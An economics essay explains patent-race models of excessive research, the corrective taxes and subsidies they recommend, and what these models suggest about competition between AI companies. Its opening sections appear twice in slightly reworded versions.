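# Taxing research effort in patent races, and what carries over to AI races

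## What is a patent race, and why would anyone tax research in one?

A patent race is a contest between firms trying to make the same invention. The first to succeed gets the patent, which is the exclusive right to make and sell the invention, usually until twenty years after the application. The others get little or nothing. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray raced to invent the telephone, and their lawyers reached the US patent office on the same day in 1876.

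Economists have modelled these races mathematically since the late 1970s. In many of these models, the rivals put too much effort into research, and a tax on it would leave society better off. Most governments subsidise research instead, and other models of the same kind of race support that policy. The disagreement goes back to the 1960s, and both sides had good arguments.

### How the race works

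In a patent race, several firms compete to be the first to make the same invention. Each firm chooses a level of research effort, x. A firm that makes more effort can expect to succeed sooner, but nobody knows the date in advance because research is partly luck. The race ends when one firm succeeds. That firm receives a prize, P, which stands for the profits from the patent, and every other firm receives the loser's payoff, L. Economists often set L to zero and call the race winner-take-all. This is a simplification, since a real loser may keep selling its old product or learn from the winner's published patent.

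Discovery depends partly on luck, so economists give each firm a discovery rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it makes the invention, given that nobody has made it yet. The patent literature calls this the hazard rate. More effort raises the rate, so it is convenient to measure effort, x, by the rate it produces. A firm with x = 0.33 has a discovery rate of 0.33 a year.

In the simplest models, that rate stays constant for as long as the race lasts. At 0.33 a year, the expected wait is 1/0.33, or about three years. The chance that the firm is still waiting after t years is e^(−0.33t), which is 72% after one year and 37% after three. If the firm hasn't succeeded after three years, or even after ten, it should still expect to wait about three more. Under this memoryless assumption, past effort doesn't make success any more likely, just as a die that has missed six twenty times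 in a row is no more likely to land on it next.

If a second firm with the same rate joins, the two rates sum to about 0.67. The expected wait for the invention halves to a year and a half, and each firm has an even chance of being first. Nothing about the race changes until somebody wins, so being in it is worth the same to a firm on every day it lasts. This value is called the race value, V, and the mathematics is short because V is constant.

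The assumption suits a search through thousands of candidate compounds better than a project that advances by stages, where a firm can know it has fallen behind. As *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts, economists were already modeling races in the 1980s in which firms watched each other's progress, overtook one another and gave up when they were too far behind.

### Why markets might research too little

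Kenneth Arrow made the best-known case for subsidizing research in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He treated an invention as information and gave three reasons why a free market produces too little of it.

One reason firms hold back on research is that they dislike risk, and nobody can predict what research will yield. Firms normally handle risk by buying insurance, but a firm insured against failure has less reason to succeed. A large corporation can in effect insure itself by running many small projects, though Arrow thought this only partly solved the problem.

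Another is that information leaks. Using it reveals some of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Arrow imagined an inventor who finds, after elaborate tests, that some metal withstands high heat. A second inventor then tries chemically related metals. The second inventor is using the first one's discovery and ought to pay for it, but no workable patent law could enforce every such payment. Even an honest sale is difficult, because the buyer can't judge what the information is worth until he has it, and by then he doesn't need to pay.

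Arrow's remaining reason is what he called increasing returns in use. Once information exists, sharing it costs almost nothing, so the ideal price is close to zero. But at a price of zero nobody earns anything from research, and any higher price turns away some people who could have used the invention.

Arrow then set the leaks aside, let the inventor charge any royalty he liked, and found that he could still earn less than the invention was worth. If a new process cuts an industry's costs a little, the inventor can take the whole saving as a royalty. If a major invention cuts them drastically, the most profitable price is lower than the old one, and customers keep the difference. This uncaptured benefit, B, matters throughout the theory of patent races. It is what people outside the race gain when the invention arrives, beyond what they could have expected by waiting. Arrow concluded that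 the government, or some other body that does not base its decisions on profit and loss, would have to pay for research.

There is only one inventor in Arrow's calculation, though. Nobody else is about to find the same thing a month later.

### Why they might rush

Kitch's *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* describes the standard view that patents reward inventors by letting them capture returns other people would otherwise take, and so bring private spending on invention closer to its value for society. Kitch quotes the economist Arthur Pigou, who saw patent law in much the same way. But a reward for coming first also encourages inventors to hurry, which costs money.

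Barzel (1968), in *Optimal timing of innovations*, studied when an invention should arrive. Even a good invention can come too early. Suppose a device costs 100 to develop, the interest rate is 5%, and the device's yearly benefit is small now but grows by 2% a year with the market. Waiting a year saves 5 in interest but forgoes that year's benefit, so the best time to develop the device is when the benefit reaches 5 a year.

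An inventor who waits for that moment will find that somebody else has gone first. Suppose for simplicity that the patent lasts forever and captures the whole benefit. It is then worth having as soon as the entire future stream of benefits is worth 100. With these figures, that happens when the benefit is only 3 a year, about 25 years sooner. Whoever moves then just breaks even, because the early expense cancels the whole gain that waiting would have brought.

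In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), Jack Hirshleifer asked what it is worth to know something before other people do. He accepted Arrow's reasons for expecting too little research but added "a hitherto unrecognized force operating in the opposite direction". In his example, a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society, through better breeding. An owner who is sure of his horse expects to make $90 from the race, which is not enough to pay for it alone. But several owners, each sure of his own horse, will gladly split the cost, and society then spends $100 to learn something worth $5.

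Betting is an extreme case, since the owners cannot all be right, but Hirshleifer found the same incentive in invention. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years and a good deal of money trying to enforce the patent, with little success. But he was the first to know that the prices of cotton and the land that grew it were about to move, and he could have speculated on that. Gains from such speculation come from whoever is on the other side of the trade, so they reward being first without any matching benefit to society. An inventor who collected them on top of the royalties from a perfect patent would be overpaid.

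Hirshleifer argued that the speculative profits might be more than enough to induce an invention or might fall far short, because nothing ties their size to the size of the invention's benefit. He called his position agnostic, and did not say that patents should be abolished or research discouraged. I think agnosticism is the right reading of the whole early debate, because Arrow and his critics had found real forces that pull in opposite directions, and neither side could measure one against the other.

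## What is a patent race, and why would anyone tax research in one?

A patent race is a contest between firms trying to make the same invention. The first to succeed gets the patent, the exclusive right to make and sell the invention, usually for twenty years from the application. The others get little or nothing. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray raced to invent the telephone, and their lawyers reached the US patent office on the same day in 1876.

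Economists have modelled patent races mathematically since the late 1970s. In many of the models, the rivals research too hard, and a tax on research would leave society better off. Most governments do the opposite and subsidise research, and other models of the same kind of race support subsidies. The disagreement goes back to the 1960s, before the models, and both sides had good arguments.

### How the race works

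In a patent race, several firms compete to be first to make the same invention. Each chooses a level of research effort, x. More effort brings the expected date of success closer, but the actual date is uncertain because research is partly luck. The race ends when one firm succeeds. That firm receives a prize, P, which represents the profits from the patent, and every other firm receives the loser's payoff, L. Economists often set L to zero and call the race winner-take-all. This is a simplification, since a real loser may keep selling its old product or learn from the winner's published patent.

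Economists model the luck by giving each firm a discovery rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it makes the invention, given that nobody has made it yet. The patent literature calls this the hazard rate. More effort raises the rate, so it is convenient to measure a firm's effort, x, by the rate it produces. A firm with x = 0.33 has a discovery rate of 0.33 a year.

The simplest models hold that rate constant for as long as the race lasts. At 0.33 a year, the expected wait is 1/0.33, or about three years. The chance that the firm is still waiting after t years is e^(−0.33t), which is 72% after one year and 37% after three. If the firm has not succeeded after three years, or even after ten, it can still expect to wait about three more. Under this memoryless assumption, past effort does not change the firm's future chance of success, just as a die that has missed six twenty times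 in a row is no more likely to land on six next time.

If a second firm with the same rate joins the race, the two rates sum to about 0.67. The expected wait for the invention halves to a year and a half, and each firm has an even chance of being first. Nothing about the race changes until somebody wins, so being in it is worth the same to a firm every day until then. This worth is called the race value, V, and the mathematics is short because V is constant.

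The assumption suits a search through thousands of candidate compounds better than a project that advances in stages, where a firm can know it has fallen behind. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that economists in the 1980s were already building models in which firms respond to each other's progress, leapfrog one another and become discouraged when they fall behind.

### Why markets might research too little

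Kenneth Arrow made the best-known case for public support of research in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He treated an invention as a piece of information and gave three reasons why a free market produces too little of it.

One is risk. Nobody can fully predict what research will yield, so firms that dislike risk do less of it. Insurance is the usual remedy, but a firm insured against failure has less reason to succeed. A large corporation can in effect insure itself by running many small projects, though Arrow thought this an imperfect solution.

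Another problem is that information leaks. Using it reveals some of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. In Arrow's example, one inventor runs elaborate tests and finds that a metal withstands high heat. A second inventor then examines chemically related metals. The second inventor is using the first one's discovery and ought to pay for it, but a patent law that charged for every such use would be impossibly complicated. Even a straightforward sale is difficult, because the buyer cannot judge what the information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay.

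Arrow's remaining reason is increasing returns in use. Once information exists, sharing it costs almost nothing, so the ideal price is close to zero. But nobody earns anything from research at that price, and any price that rewards the inventor turns away some people who could have used the invention.

Arrow then set the leaks aside, let the inventor charge any royalty, and found that the inventor could still earn less than the invention was worth to society. If a new process cuts a competitive industry's costs a little, the inventor can take the whole saving as a royalty. If it cuts them drastically, the most profitable price is lower than the old one, so customers get part of the benefit. In a patent race, the uncaptured benefit, B, is what people outside the race gain when the invention arrives, beyond what they could have expected by waiting. Arrow concluded that the government, or some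 other body not guided by profit and loss, would have to finance research.

There is only one inventor in Arrow's calculation, though. Nobody else is about to find the same thing a month later.

### Why they might rush

Kitch, in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, describes the usual view that patents reward inventors by letting them capture returns other people would otherwise take, which brings private spending on invention closer to the value of the result for society. But because the reward is for coming first, it also encourages inventors to spend money on hurrying.

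Barzel (1968), in *Optimal timing of innovations*, studied when an invention should arrive. Even a good invention can come too early. Suppose, for illustration, that a device costs 100 to develop, the interest rate is 5%, and the device would bring a yearly benefit that is small now but grows by 2% a year with the market. Delaying development by a year saves 5 in interest but forgoes that year's benefit, so the best time to develop the device is when the benefit reaches 5 a year.

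An inventor who waits for that moment will find that somebody else has already gone ahead. Suppose for simplicity that the patent lasts forever and captures the whole benefit. It is then worth having as soon as the entire future stream of benefits is worth 100. With these figures, that happens when the benefit is only 3 a year, about 25 years sooner. Whoever invents then just breaks even, because the cost of acting so early cancels the whole gain that waiting would have brought.

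In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Jack Hirshleifer (1971) asked what it is worth to know something before other people do. Economists had standard reasons for expecting too little research, and Hirshleifer described "a hitherto unrecognized force operating in the opposite direction". In his example, a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society because it improves breeding. An owner who is sure of his horse expects to make $90 by speculating on it, which is not enough to pay for the race alone. But several owners, each sure of his own horse, will gladly split the cost, so society spends $100 to learn something worth $5.

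Betting is an extreme case, since the owners cannot all be right, but Hirshleifer saw the same effect in invention. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, mostly without success, to enforce the patent. But he was the first to know that the gin would change the prices of cotton and cotton land, and he could have speculated on them. Whoever took the other side of those trades would have lost what he gained. Such gains reward being first without any matching benefit to society, and an inventor who also had a perfect patent would be overpaid.

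Hirshleifer ended up agnostic about whether to keep patents. The speculative profits might be more than enough to motivate an invention or might fall well short, because nothing ties their size to the invention's benefit. Agnosticism seems right for the early debate as a whole, since Arrow and Hirshleifer had each found a real effect but neither could measure which was larger.

### The fishing ground and the corrective tax

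An undiscovered invention is like a fishing ground that nobody owns. Anyone may try for it, and what one person takes, others cannot have. *Intertemporal Common Property Equilibria* (Hartwick, 1980) gives the usual intuition that there will be too much fishing today in such fisheries.

Suppose each boat on a lake catches 12 tonnes of fish a week, less one tonne for every boat on the water, and costs the equivalent of 2 tonnes to run. Boats keep arriving until there are ten and none makes a profit. Total profit is highest with five boats, which would make 5 tonnes each, or 25 in all. But a sixth owner would still join, because he would make 4 tonnes and would not bear the one-tonne loss to each of the other five boats.

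If every boat is charged 5 tonnes a week, which is the harm the sixth would do, the sixth stays ashore. The 25 tonnes collected from the other five go to the public instead of being lost to wasted trips. This is a corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou. It equals the harm an action does to others, measured at the best attainable outcome. Measuring the harm on the crowded lake would set the tax too high. A tenth boat there reduces the catch of each of the other nine by a tonne, and a charge of 9 tonnes would leave a single boat on the water. Where an action helps other people, the harm is negative and the tax becomes a subsidy.

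In a patent race, a firm's extra effort hurts its rivals but benefits people outside the race. If one of the two firms with discovery rates of 0.33 doubles its effort, its chance of winning rises from a half to two thirds, and its rival's chance falls by the same amount. Economists use the term "business stealing" for the part of a firm's gain from winning that is only a loss to its rivals, and it is a reason to tax effort. The extra effort also brings the expected discovery date forward by six months, from a year and a half to a year. People outside the race then get the benefits that the winner doesn't capture sooner, which is a reason to subsidize effort.

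### Why the comparison with AI

A few companies are competing to build the most capable AI systems. Their leaders put a high value on being first, and some of them also say that the research could endanger everyone. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic shared a panel at Davos. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis thought a "slightly slower pace" might be good but would require coordination. Amodei, who expected human-level AI sooner, said he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline. When the moderator pointed out that he could slow down, Amodei said he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes a separate interview from that week, in which Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked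 Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, and he answered, "I think so."

Both men have since gone further. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and within hours Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had endorsed it, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Amodei kept the condition from Davos that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies led China's. Anthropic then took a small step beyond stating a preference. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks. The purpose was to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend), according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.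 Anthropic wants other companies to do the same but did not wait for them, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

If rival firms all want to slow down, that alone is weak evidence that their research is dangerous. Two firms in an ordinary patent race would also like to agree to slow down, because each would spend less on research and keep the same chance of winning, while their customers would wait longer for the invention. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, expressed a similar suspicion in September. He wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic did not slow down voluntarily, their appeals were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

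Unlike a standard patent race, an AI race may have a catastrophe rate, which is the chance per unit of time that development causes a shared disaster. In a standard patent race, one firm's research can deprive its rivals of the prize, but it does not put lives at risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race with a catastrophe rate, the danger depends on how far the leading firm has advanced the technology, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. More research normally benefits people outside a patent race, but it can harm them when it risks a catastrophe.

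## Why do competing firms research too much in the standard models?

In the simplest version of the founding patent-race models, firms research too much solely because of business stealing. The winner's prize is the invention's whole value to society, so outsiders gain nothing, and none of the founding models includes a shared danger.

Suppose two identical firms race for a patent worth P = $120 million. The loser gets nothing, and the interest rate, r, is 10% a year. A discovery rate of x costs a firm $130x² million, so doubling the rate quadruples the cost. The outcome depends partly on when the firm has to pay.

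### Paying once, up front

In Loury's *Market Structure And Innovation* (1979), each firm buys its whole research programme on the first day. Let a be the discovery rates of all its rivals added together, and K(x) the one-off cost of a rate of x. The firm's expected profit is

P·x/(x + a + r) − K(x)

Without interest, the fraction would be x/(x + a), the firm's chance of coming first. Interest reduces the value of a prize that arrives late, which has the same effect on the fraction as adding a rival with a discovery rate of r.

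The firm raises x until the last bit of effort costs as much as it brings in. Writing K′(x) for the cost of a little more x, this first-order condition is

K′(x) = P(a + r)/(x + a + r)²

A new rival increases a, which raises both the top and the bottom of the fraction on the right-hand side. The top grows because the firm can take more from others by hurrying, and the bottom grows because the firm's effort is now a smaller part of the total. The second effect is larger, so the fraction shrinks, whenever a + r is larger than x. This is always true with two or more identical firms, because one equal rival already makes a as large as x. Each firm therefore reduces its effort when a new rival enters.

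Adding a first rival can instead raise the rate a firm chooses. With the costs above, a firm alone chooses a rate of 0.30 and a firm with one rival chooses 0.34. The rate then falls to 0.31 with three firms and 0.29 with four.

Total research effort still rises when a new firm enters. Loury's proof depends on the stability condition that if one firm does a little more research, the others together cut back by less than that amount. Under this condition, the newcomer adds more research than the others cut, so the invention arrives sooner on average.

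### Paying for as long as the race lasts

Lee and Wilde (1980) reworked the model under the same title, *Market Structure and Innovation*, and changed how firms pay for research. Each firm now spends c(x) a year until one of them wins and they all stop. A firm may also pay a fixed fee to enter, but once paid, the fee no longer affects how much effort the firm chooses.

Race value, V, makes this version easy to solve. If being in the race is worth V, it has to yield the same return as V dollars in the bank:

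rV = x(P − V) − aV − c(x)

At rate x the firm wins, collecting P but giving up its place in a race worth V. At rate a somebody else wins and it loses V. Meanwhile it spends c(x). Solving for V gives the firm's payoff:

V = (xP − c(x))/(x + a + r)

The first-order condition is very short:

c′(x) = P − V

A firm increases its research effort until the marginal cost of effort equals P − V, where P is the value of winning and V is the value of still being in the race. A new rival lowers V but doesn't change P, so every firm works harder.

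With two firms and yearly costs of 130x², each firm chooses a rate of one third, the 0.33 in the earlier example. Each spends $14.4 million a year, and its place in the race, V, is worth $33.3 million. If a third firm joins, V drops to $21.7 million and each firm raises its rate to 0.38.

| Number of firms | Rate per firm, cost up front | Total rate | Rate per firm, yearly cost | Total rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
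| 2 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 1.14 | 0.40 | 1.60 |

Two otherwise nearly identical models therefore give different predictions about how a firm reacts to competition. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, traced the difference to whether a firm can stop paying for research once it loses. If a firm pays up front, more rivals reduce its expected reward but not its expected cost, so it buys less research. If it pays by the year, more rivals lower its expected cost as well as its expected reward, because the race ends sooner and the firm stops paying when it loses.

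Reinganum thought the second arrangement more realistic, since firms can and would abandon a project once another firm holds the patent. That seems right for salaries and laboratory supplies, but less so for a specialised building. In her own model, firms accumulate knowledge and can change their pace of research. She too found that, with perfect patents, each firm does more research when it has more rivals.

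The disagreement matters less for a tax than it seems to. Lee and Wilde listed four of Loury's conclusions and found that two depended on how firms pay for research. The other two, that each firm does too much research and that too many firms take part, hold either way. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other.

### Too much effort from each firm

If the number of firms is fixed at two, the research efforts that maximise their combined profit are also best for society, because the prize is the invention's whole value.

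When one firm wins, the other loses its place in the race, which is worth V. The planner counts this loss, but the winner ignores it. In the race with yearly costs, the planner therefore subtracts V once more than the firm does and sets c′(x) = P − 2V. In Loury's proof for up-front costs, the planner's condition likewise includes a negative term for the harm to rivals. The firm's condition omits this term, so the firm always chooses too much research.

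In the example, the best rate is 0.17 for each firm, about half of what they choose when they compete. At that rate, each firm's place in the race would be worth $37.8 million instead of $33.3 million, and the invention would take 2.9 years on average instead of 1.5. Getting the invention sooner by competing raises the present value of the expected prize by $11.5 million, but the firms together spend an extra $20.5 million on research.

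Neither firm gains on the other by doing this, but if one of them held back alone, it would lose ground, so neither does.

### Too many firms

If any firm can enter the race, the number that do in Loury's model depends on whether small research programmes are efficient. If the first dollar of research always buys the most progress, every entrant can expect a small profit however crowded the race is, and the number of firms grows without limit. If a laboratory has to reach some minimum size before it is much use, profits fall to zero at a finite number of firms, which is still too many.

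Loury also found that, in this second case, each firm stops growing before it reaches the size that yields the most discovery per dollar, and he called this excess capacity. This is one of the two conclusions that did not hold up. Lee and Wilde showed that when firms pay as they go, a firm that at least breaks even must have grown past that size.

*Uncertainty, Industrial Structure and the Speed of R and D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) uses a race like Loury's to work out how many firms an industry would have. Firms enter as long as one more can expect to make a profit. When entry stops, the firms together expect to spend as much on research as the patent is worth to them, so if the invention has no value beyond that, society gains nothing from the race. The example of the lake with ten boats has the same result. In Reinganum's model with perfect patents, entry never stops, because a firm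 that can make its research programme as small as it likes can always expect a profit.

A fixed fee determines how many firms enter the race in the running example. Suppose each firm must pay $20 million to set up a laboratory, on top of its yearly spending. A firm alone in the race would choose a rate of 0.22 and make $42.8 million after the fee. A second firm would join because a place in a two-firm race is worth $33.3 million before the fee. A place in a three-firm race is worth $21.7 million, so a third firm would also join, for a profit of $1.7 million. A fourth firm would stay out because its place would be worth only $16 million, which is less than the fee.

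The third firm makes a profit of $1.7 million by entering, but its entry reduces the profit of each of the other two by $11.6 million. The three firms together make $5.1 million, whereas one firm alone would have made $42.8 million.

We can measure the two excesses separately. If three firms entered but each was held to 0.15, the best rate for a three-firm race, they would net $22.2 million together. So of the $37.7 million that the race wastes, $20.6 million comes from having three laboratories instead of one, and $17.1 million comes from each one doing research at too high a rate.

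A rule that limited only effort would also bring in more firms, because slowing everyone down makes a place in the race worth more. With three firms holding back, each place would be worth $27.4 million, and a fourth firm could join, hold back like the others, and still cover its fee. Unlike such a rule, a tax takes money from the firms as it slows them.

Too many firms can also enter when they aren't competing for a single patent. Tandon (1984), in *Innovation, Market Structure, and Welfare*, considered firms that do research to lower their own production costs and then compete to sell the same product. In his numerical results, free entry again brought in more firms than is best for society. To see why, consider a simple market of this kind in which doubling a firm's research cuts its production costs by about 7%, and a 1% rise in price cuts sales by about 2%. This market has room for five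 firms, but society does best with three. Five firms charge lower prices, but each repeats the others' research. Having three firms instead of five raises total welfare by only about 3%, far less than in the patent race above, because customers benefit from the extra competition.

### Searching at random

In the races so far, more research always brings the invention sooner, so every firm contributes something. Tandon's earlier paper, *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* (1983), considers research that may contribute nothing because somebody else has already tried it. It also covers inventors who collect less than the full value of what they find, so we can work out how much of that value they must collect before they do too much research.

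Firms in this model pick lines of research at random, without seeing what the others have picked. Suppose there are 100 chemical compounds, exactly one of which is a drug worth $100 million to society. Testing a compound costs $500,000, and each firm tests one.

The first test has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the drug, so it is worth $1 million on average. Later tests are worth less because the firm may pick a compound that another firm has already tested. After 60 tests, about 55% of the compounds are still untested, and the next test is worth about $550,000, which is still more than it costs. A planner who could set the number of tests but not tell firms which compounds to test would allow 69. On average, these would cover 50 different compounds, and the other 19 tests would be repeats.

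Those 19 repeats are efficient in the sense that avoiding them would have meant also giving up tests that were worth making, because a firm doesn't know beforehand whether its test will be a repeat. It would therefore be a mistake to count all duplicated projects in an industry as waste.

Firms run more than 69 tests because they decide whether to enter based on what a test earns on average, while the planner considers the marginal return, which is what one more test would add. The average matters to a firm because its test is as likely as any other to find the drug, and we assume that if several firms find it, they have equal chances of getting the patent. After 69 tests the marginal return has fallen to $500,000, but the average is about $725,000. If the finder can collect the drug's whole value, entry continues until there are 159 tests, which cost about $80 million and produce an expected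 benefit of about $80 million. Stopping at 69 would have given society an expected net gain of $15.5 million.

Suppose now that the finder collects only a share, g, of the social value. Let b be the cost of a trial divided by the marginal social benefit of the first one, which is 0.5 in the example. Tandon's condition is that firms overinvest when

g > −b ln b/(1 − b)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula follows from where the planner stops. Call the number of compounds m and the drug's value W. After N tests, the share of compounds that nobody has tried is about e^(−N/m). The next test is worth that share of what the first one was worth, so the planner stops when the untried share has fallen to b. This takes N = −m ln b tests. Each costs bW/m, so together they cost −Wb ln b, and they yield an expected benefit of W(1 − b). Dividing the cost by the benefit gives the right-hand side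 of the condition. If firms collect a larger share of the benefit than this, they are still making money at the planner's stopping point, and more of them will enter.

With b = 0.5 the threshold is 69%, so an industry whose inventors collect three quarters of an invention's value does too much research, even though each inventor is underpaid by Arrow's standard. With b = 0.1, where a test costs $100,000, the threshold is 26%. The planner would then allow 230 tests, 140 of them repeats, while firms that collected the full value would run about 1,000.

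The case that firms overinvest is strongest where a trial costs little compared with the value of what it might find, and it nearly disappears for projects that are barely worth starting. At b = 0.9, firms overinvest only if an inventor collects more than 95% of the value. Below that threshold they invest too little, and if g is less than b nobody does any research, because even the first trial loses money.

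A tax could cut the number of tests from 159 to 69, but it would not stop firms from testing the same compounds. Assigning a different compound to each of 100 firms would cost $50 million and be certain to find the drug. The net gain would be $50 million, more than three times what the best tax achieves. Most of the avoidable loss in this example comes from secrecy, and sharing information about who is testing what would do more good than discouraging research.

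Real researchers don't choose lines of research blindly. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, they can tell promising lines from unpromising ones, and they spread out until every active line is equally worth joining. Each newcomer lowers the returns of those already on the line and ignores that loss. Because the loss is larger on some lines than on others, competition also sends researchers to the wrong lines. Taxing all research at one rate would not correct this.

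### What the result depends on

All of the races above have one prize. If each firm were working on its own invention, one firm's success would take nothing from the others. Each would then choose the same rate as a firm working alone, which is 0.22 in the example with yearly costs, and that would be the right amount. Adding a second firm that is after the same patent raises each firm's rate to 0.33.

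The races are also winner-take-all. In the example, the losing firm loses its place in the race, worth $33.3 million, and gets nothing in return. Any payoff to the loser would reduce both that loss and the harm a faster rival does. Imitation can even reverse some of the results above. Reinganum gave an example in which copying is free and each firm does less research as the number of rivals grows.

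Races may also have benefits that these models leave out. In *Optimal Rules for Patent Races* (Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin, 2002), a patent office sets the length of the race by deciding how far a project must advance to earn a patent. When the firms have similar costs and rewarding the winner does little harm elsewhere in the economy, the best policy is to grant the patent early, which avoids most of the wasted effort. A longer race is better when the patent office can't tell efficient firms from inefficient ones, because an inefficient firm is less likely to win a long race by luck. It is also better when a large prize is too costly to offer, because competition then provides some of the missing motivation.

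The most important assumption is probably that the prize equals the invention's full value to society. Arrow had already given reasons to doubt this, and the running example shows how large the gap would have to be. Two firms working at a rate of 0.33 would be doing exactly the right amount of research only if people outside the race gained about $256 million on the day the invention arrived, more than twice the prize. The figure is so high because the race is short. Without any extra effort, those people could expect the invention in a year and a half, and that prospect is already worth $222 million to them. The uncaptured benefit, B, is the remaining $33 million or so.

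## What tax or subsidy do the patent race models recommend?

In the race with yearly costs, a firm raises its effort until c′(x) = P − V, while a planner with two firms would stop at c′(x) = P − 2V. A tax of V per unit of discovery rate makes the firm's condition match the planner's. This formula applies to two firms when the loser gets nothing and outsiders gain nothing. Other cases need a slightly longer one.

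### Deriving the tax

Suppose n identical firms are racing for a prize P, and each loser gets L. Each firm pays a tax t per unit of its discovery rate, so a firm working at rate x pays tx a year. Each year the government returns the revenue to the firms in equal lump sums R. It fixes R in advance, so a firm can't increase its refund by working harder.

As before, a place in the race has to yield the same return as money in the bank. With a for the rivals' combined discovery rate, this gives

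rV = x(P − V) − a(V − L) − c(x) − tx + R

The refund doesn't depend on x, so the firm chooses the rate at which

c′(x) = P − V − t

The planner also counts everybody else. Let G be what people outside the race gain on the day the invention arrives, and U what the prospect of it is worth to them while they wait. When one firm succeeds, society gains P + (n − 1)L + G. It gives up n places in the race, each worth V, and the outsiders' prospect, worth U. The planner therefore wants

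c′(x) = P + (n − 1)L + G − nV − U

G − U is the uncaptured benefit, B. The firm makes the planner's choice if

t = (n − 1)(V − L) − B

Here V is the value of a place in the race when every firm works at the best rate, and L is the loser's payoff. When one firm succeeds, each of its n − 1 rivals loses its place and receives L instead, a harm of V − L, so the total business stealing is (n − 1)(V − L). B is what outsiders gain from the success without paying the firm for it, so it reduces the tax. If B is larger than the business stealing, or if L is larger than V, the tax can become negative, making it a subsidy.

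In the running example, V is $37.8 million at the best rate, so the tax is $37.8 million per unit of discovery rate. A firm working at the best rate of 0.17 would pay a little over $6 million a year and get the same amount back. The tax rises with the number of rivals, because each success ends the race for more firms. It would be $54.8 million with three firms and $64.9 million with four.

Tax offices can observe a firm's spending more easily than its discovery rate. At the best rate in the two-firm race, raising the discovery rate by one more unit would cost $44.3 million a year. An 85% tax on research spending therefore has the same effect as a charge of $37.8 million per unit.

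The table applies the formula to two firms competing for a prize of $120 million. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Best rate per firm | V | L | B | Tax per unit of discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders gain nothing | 0.17 | 37.8 | 0 | 0 | 37.8 |
| Outsiders gain 120 | 0.26 | 36.2 | 0 | 19.5 | 16.7 |
| Outsiders gain 256 | 0.33 | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Outsiders gain 400 | 0.40 | 30.2 | 0 | 44.4 | −14.2 |
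| Loser can imitate freely | 0.26 | 86.5 | 120 | 0 | −33.5 |

The formula implies a tax even when outsiders gain as much as the winner. Outsiders gain $120 million from the invention, but the prospect of it was already worth $100.5 million to them, so only the remaining $19.5 million counts against the tax. Comparing an invention's total benefit to the public with the winner's profit therefore doesn't show that research needs a subsidy, because the comparison ignores how soon a rival would have made the same invention.

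Measuring the harm in the race as it stands would also give the wrong tax. On the crowded lake, that made the tax too high. In the running example it makes the tax too low, because a place in that race is worth only $33.3 million. A tax of that size would slow each firm to about 0.19 instead of 0.17. The same difficulty arises in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026), which compares the social and private returns to each firm's research. A subsidy changes what firms do, and this changes the gap between the two returns, so today's gap does not directly give the right rate.

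### When losing pays better than racing

The prize for losing can matter as much as the benefit to outsiders. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski 2008) compares a winner-take-all race with one in which the loser can copy the invention immediately and for free. Both races have two firms, an interest rate of 0.05 and a yearly research cost of x²/2. The winner's prize is 0.23 (0.2308 before rounding). This is the running example in different units. Each unit of money in Doraszelski's race is worth $520 million, and everything takes twice as long as in the running example.

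When the winner takes all, each firm works at a rate of 0.167, about twice the optimum of 0.085. With free imitation, each works at 0.073, well below the optimum of 0.129. As a result, the firms together make 12% less than they could have in the first race and 5% less in the second.

Doraszelski corrects the races by changing the rewards and does not calculate a tax. Applying the formula to his numbers gives a tax of about 0.073 for the winner-take-all race and a subsidy of about 0.064 for the race with free imitation. These figures apply if the government returns the tax revenue to the firms, or collects the cost of the subsidy from them, in equal lump sums.

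Under free imitation, a firm that does no research gets the full prize as soon as its rival succeeds. Each firm would rather the other did the research, which economists call a waiting game. Because one firm's extra effort helps its rival, the recommended policy is a subsidy instead of a tax.

If outsiders gain nothing, the tax falls to zero when L equals V, which can happen even if imitation is not free. In the running example, L equals V when the loser gets $62.8 million, or 52% of the winner's prize. This is also what the race would be worth to a firm with no rival. At that point a firm is indifferent between losing and continuing to race, so having a rival makes no difference to it.

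Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989), in *Strategic R&D Policy*, describe the choice of policy in terms of a "profit incentive", the effort a firm would make with no rival, and a "competitive threat", the effort it would make if a rival were about to win. In the running example, the profit incentive is a rate of 0.22. The competitive threat is 0.46 if the loser gets nothing and zero if imitation is free. The two are equal when the loser's payoff is $62.8 million.

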